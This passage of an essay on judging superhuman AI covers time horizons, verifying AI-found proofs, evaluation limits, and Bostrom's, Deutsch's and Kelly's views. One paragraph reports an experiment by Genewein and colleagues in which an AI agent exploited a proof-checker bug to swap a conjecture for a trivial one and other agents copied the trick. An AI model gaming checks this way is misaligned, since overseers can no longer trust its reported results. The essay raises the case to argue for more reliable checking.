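The most basic limit of the time horizon as a measure is that a task no human can complete has no human completion time. A very long horizon would show that an AI can replace a great deal of human work, but not that it can do something people could never do. On this scale, even a system with a thousand-year horizon would only match what an expert might achieve by working for that long.

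### Judging answers that no human could produce

Every scale built from tasks also needs somebody to mark the answers, and in mathematics the marker can be much less able than the solver. A square matrix of complex numbers always maps at least one line through the origin into itself. The invariant subspace problem is to determine whether something similar is true in infinitely many dimensions, where bounded linear operators take the place of matrices. It would be true if every such operator on a separable Hilbert space mapped some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself.

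Mathematicians had tried for decades to solve the invariant subspace problem. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which solves it by constructing a counterexample, an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. The researchers had to follow the argument but not find it, and proof checkers need no mathematical insight because they only test whether each line follows from earlier ones.

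Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one and that the checking program works. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Some agents reported this and eventually organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. More capable systems will probably be better at finding such bugs, so checking has to become more reliable as systems improve.

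Outside mathematics, people can sometimes check an answer by seeing what happens. They can run a program's tests or compare a forecast with the next day's weather. Testing a new drug takes longer, but a trial can show whether patients recover even if no one understands why the drug works.

Advice on strategy or policy is much harder to evaluate. A government that follows an AI's advice on a trade dispute never learns what the alternative would have produced, and good advice can end badly through bad luck. Suppose a human adviser's recommendations work out 60 per cent of the time and an AI's 70 per cent, a large improvement. Researchers would need about 350 comparable decisions from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few governments face that many comparable trade disputes, and people would also disagree about which outcomes counted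 as successes.

Another option is to let AI systems judge one another, but the evidence so far on AI judgement in areas without clear answers is discouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Both results depend on human opinions, so they could reflect humans' failure to recognise superior work. That seems unlikely for the test designs, because METR's staff use such tests every day and would notice a helpful one.

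According to Genewein and colleagues, designing a practical test of *general* superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem. They suggest generating tests automatically, for example by having systems compete against each other, or setting open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Competition shows which system is better at a contest, but people still have to decide whether the contest matters. Scientific progress clearly matters, but feedback on it is slow and irregular. It will therefore be harder to show that an AI is superhuman at strategy than at mathematics, even if it is superhuman at both.

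### Speed, numbers and quality

One AI could be better than people because it thinks faster, while another could have ideas that no person would ever have. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group or individual across many general fields.
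- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better.

A mind running a million times faster than a person's could do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence that grow with computing power, and three of them support this form of superintelligence. An AI can take in information faster (today's language models can read several books in seconds), process it faster, and hold much more of it in memory. A fourth advantage is that an AI can move to a different computer, so it can benefit from better hardware as soon as it exists.

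Faster thinking does not speed up everything else. If a tenth of a project's time goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast. Genewein and colleagues make this point about chemical reactions, biological growth and the manufacture of computer chips. Speed should therefore give a larger advantage in mathematics than in medicine.

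The other two advantages on their list apply to groups of AIs. Developers can copy an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share what each of them learns. A retiring surgeon's successor needs years of training, but a copy of a trained AI is ready immediately. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They expect the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, in a little over a year, running 18 times as many artificial researchers would cost what running the original number costs now.

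Adding people helps most when they can divide a problem into parts. A thousand readers can search a thousand archives in the time one reader needs to search one, but a thousand average chess players together do not match a world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. The group played much better than its average member, and Kasparov found the game extremely demanding, but he won. Genewein and colleagues leave open how many research problems resemble the archives and how many resemble the chess game.

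Evidence of quality superintelligence is harder to find. One possible test is whether a team of experts could reach the AI's answer with much more time, such as 50 years. If they could, the AI's advantage on that problem may be only speed or numbers, but if no amount of time would be enough, the advantage is quality. The test would take too long to run, and time horizons cannot detect a quality advantage at all because their unit is human working time.

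Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner that might rule out quality superintelligence for systems like today's. These systems learn mostly from text in which people have already turned the world into concepts, so they may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. If so, everything superhuman about them would come from speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues think that a modern model trained on as much text as today's models get, but containing only the science that existed before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

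That may be true, but it would not show that individual humans have an ability the model lacks. No person with only those texts would have arrived at general relativity either. Reaching it took more than two centuries of work by many people, who could also do experiments. The invariant subspace counterexample shows that a model can settle a question that had been open for decades. It does not refute the hypothesis, because people had already posed that question using their own concepts.

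### Deutsch's argument that nothing is beyond human understanding

The physicist David Deutsch argues that quality superintelligence is impossible. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the working of any mind, if it has enough time and memory.
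2. The human brain is a universal computer, especially with the help of paper or machines to extend its memory.
3. Humans can also create new explanations, and no explanation lies permanently outside their reach.
4. A machine could therefore understand nothing that humans could not, and could differ from them only in speed and memory.
5. Humans can make up for those differences by using computers themselves.

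The first premise has wide support, since physicists know of no process that a suitable computer could not simulate in principle. The second is true in the sense discussed earlier, that a patient person with enough paper can follow any program by hand. But following a program doesn't require understanding it. Someone could work through a chess program's calculations and play a brilliant move without knowing why it was good. The first two premises therefore show only that people could reproduce an AI's answers.

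The evidence is weaker for Deutsch's third premise, which he needs to get from reproducing answers to understanding them. He can point to the record of science, in which people have explained starlight, heredity and the motion of the planets, all once mysterious, with brains that evolved for other purposes. But this record contains only the explanations that people found. If some explanations were beyond us, they would be missing from it, and we would see only unsolved problems. Deutsch could answer that something nobody can explain well is not understandable. But that would protect his conclusion by defining "understandable" to fit it, unless he also showed that no other mind could do better.

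A comparison with chimpanzees seems to count against him. Their brains are about a third the size of ours and are made of similar cells. Chimpanzees taught to sign learned over a hundred signs but little or no grammar, and nobody expects a chimpanzee to work out algebra even if it lived for a thousand years. If a modest change in the brain can open up whole subjects that more time would not, a further change might let machines understand subjects that we could not, however much time we had.

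Deutsch replies that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees have not. Computers have a similar threshold. A basic pocket calculator can do only a few operations however long it runs, whereas a universal computer can run any program. More advanced universal computers are faster and have more memory, but none yet built can compute something that another universal computer could not. If understanding works the same way, there would be no further gap above humans like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

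This reply is consistent, so the chimpanzee comparison does not refute Deutsch, but the reply does not prove him right either. Alan Turing defined precisely what it means to follow a program, and then proved that one machine could imitate all others of the same type. Nobody has given a comparable definition of understanding or proved that human minds have reached its upper limit, so whether quality superintelligence is possible in principle remains open.

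In practice the limits of time and memory may matter just as much. Suppose the shortest explanation of some disease were ten million pages long. Someone who read 100 pages a day would need about 274 years to finish it, and would have forgotten most of the beginning long before then. People often get round such limits by inventing concepts that compress many details into one, as chemists did with the periodic table. But not everything can be compressed, and if an explanation depends on thousands of interacting parts with no simpler pattern, a person could perhaps check any page of it without ever understanding how the whole fits together.

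Groups can share such work, but then each member understands only a part. A computer can help a person understand the whole, but the person must still do the understanding. If an AI reads the ten million pages and recommends a treatment, the patient benefits, but the doctor is relying on the AI's understanding. Deutsch might still be right that the doctor could understand the material with a larger memory and a much longer life. That possibility is philosophically important, but it would matter very little to a patient who needs treatment this year.

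### Kelly's objection that there is no "above"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. He thinks the common picture of intelligence as a ladder, rising from mice through chimpanzees and humans to superintelligence, is as mistaken as ranking species by how evolved they are. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts for months, which most people could not do, and a calculator is far better than people at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce many unfamiliar kinds of mind, each better than ours in some respects and worse in others.

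Experiments with chimpanzees support part of Kelly's argument. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then covered them. A young chimpanzee named Ayumu was better than university students at touching the covered numerals in order. Later work suggested that people could catch up with enough practice. Even if they couldn't, no one would conclude that humans and chimpanzees are equally able overall, because we give language and reasoning more weight than brief visual memory. Kelly is right that we can't get those weights from any measurement.

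A system that exceeds the best humans on every dimension is above them whatever the weights, so his conclusion goes too far. Economists and engineers call this Pareto dominance. Suppose the best human scores are 10 for reasoning, 10 for memory and 10 for social skill, each on its own scale. A system that scores 12, 500 and 11 is above the best humans, but one that scores 100, 500 and 9 can't be ranked against them until somebody chooses weights. "Above" is well defined even with a hundred dimensions, though it applies to fewer systems as dimensions are added.

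Dominance does not give a single measure of how far a system is above humans. The system with scores of 12, 500 and 11 is only slightly above humans in social skill and probably far above them in memory, and an average of the two gaps would be no more informative than the gaps themselves. Measuring each gap also requires a scale that extends beyond human scores. Researchers have such scales for some abilities, such as solving well-specified software tasks, but not for others, such as giving good political advice.

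Engineering trade-offs do not rule out a system that exceeds humans on every dimension. Kelly could argue that they do, since a sports car cannot also be the best lorry, but such a system does not have to be the best possible on every dimension, and humans face trade-offs too. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull small enough for birth, while a data centre can use millions of times as much power and hold many specialised systems that pass work to one another. Kelly's argument describes the AI systems of late 2026 well, since they are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, but it gives no reason to expect that every future system will be worse than people at something.
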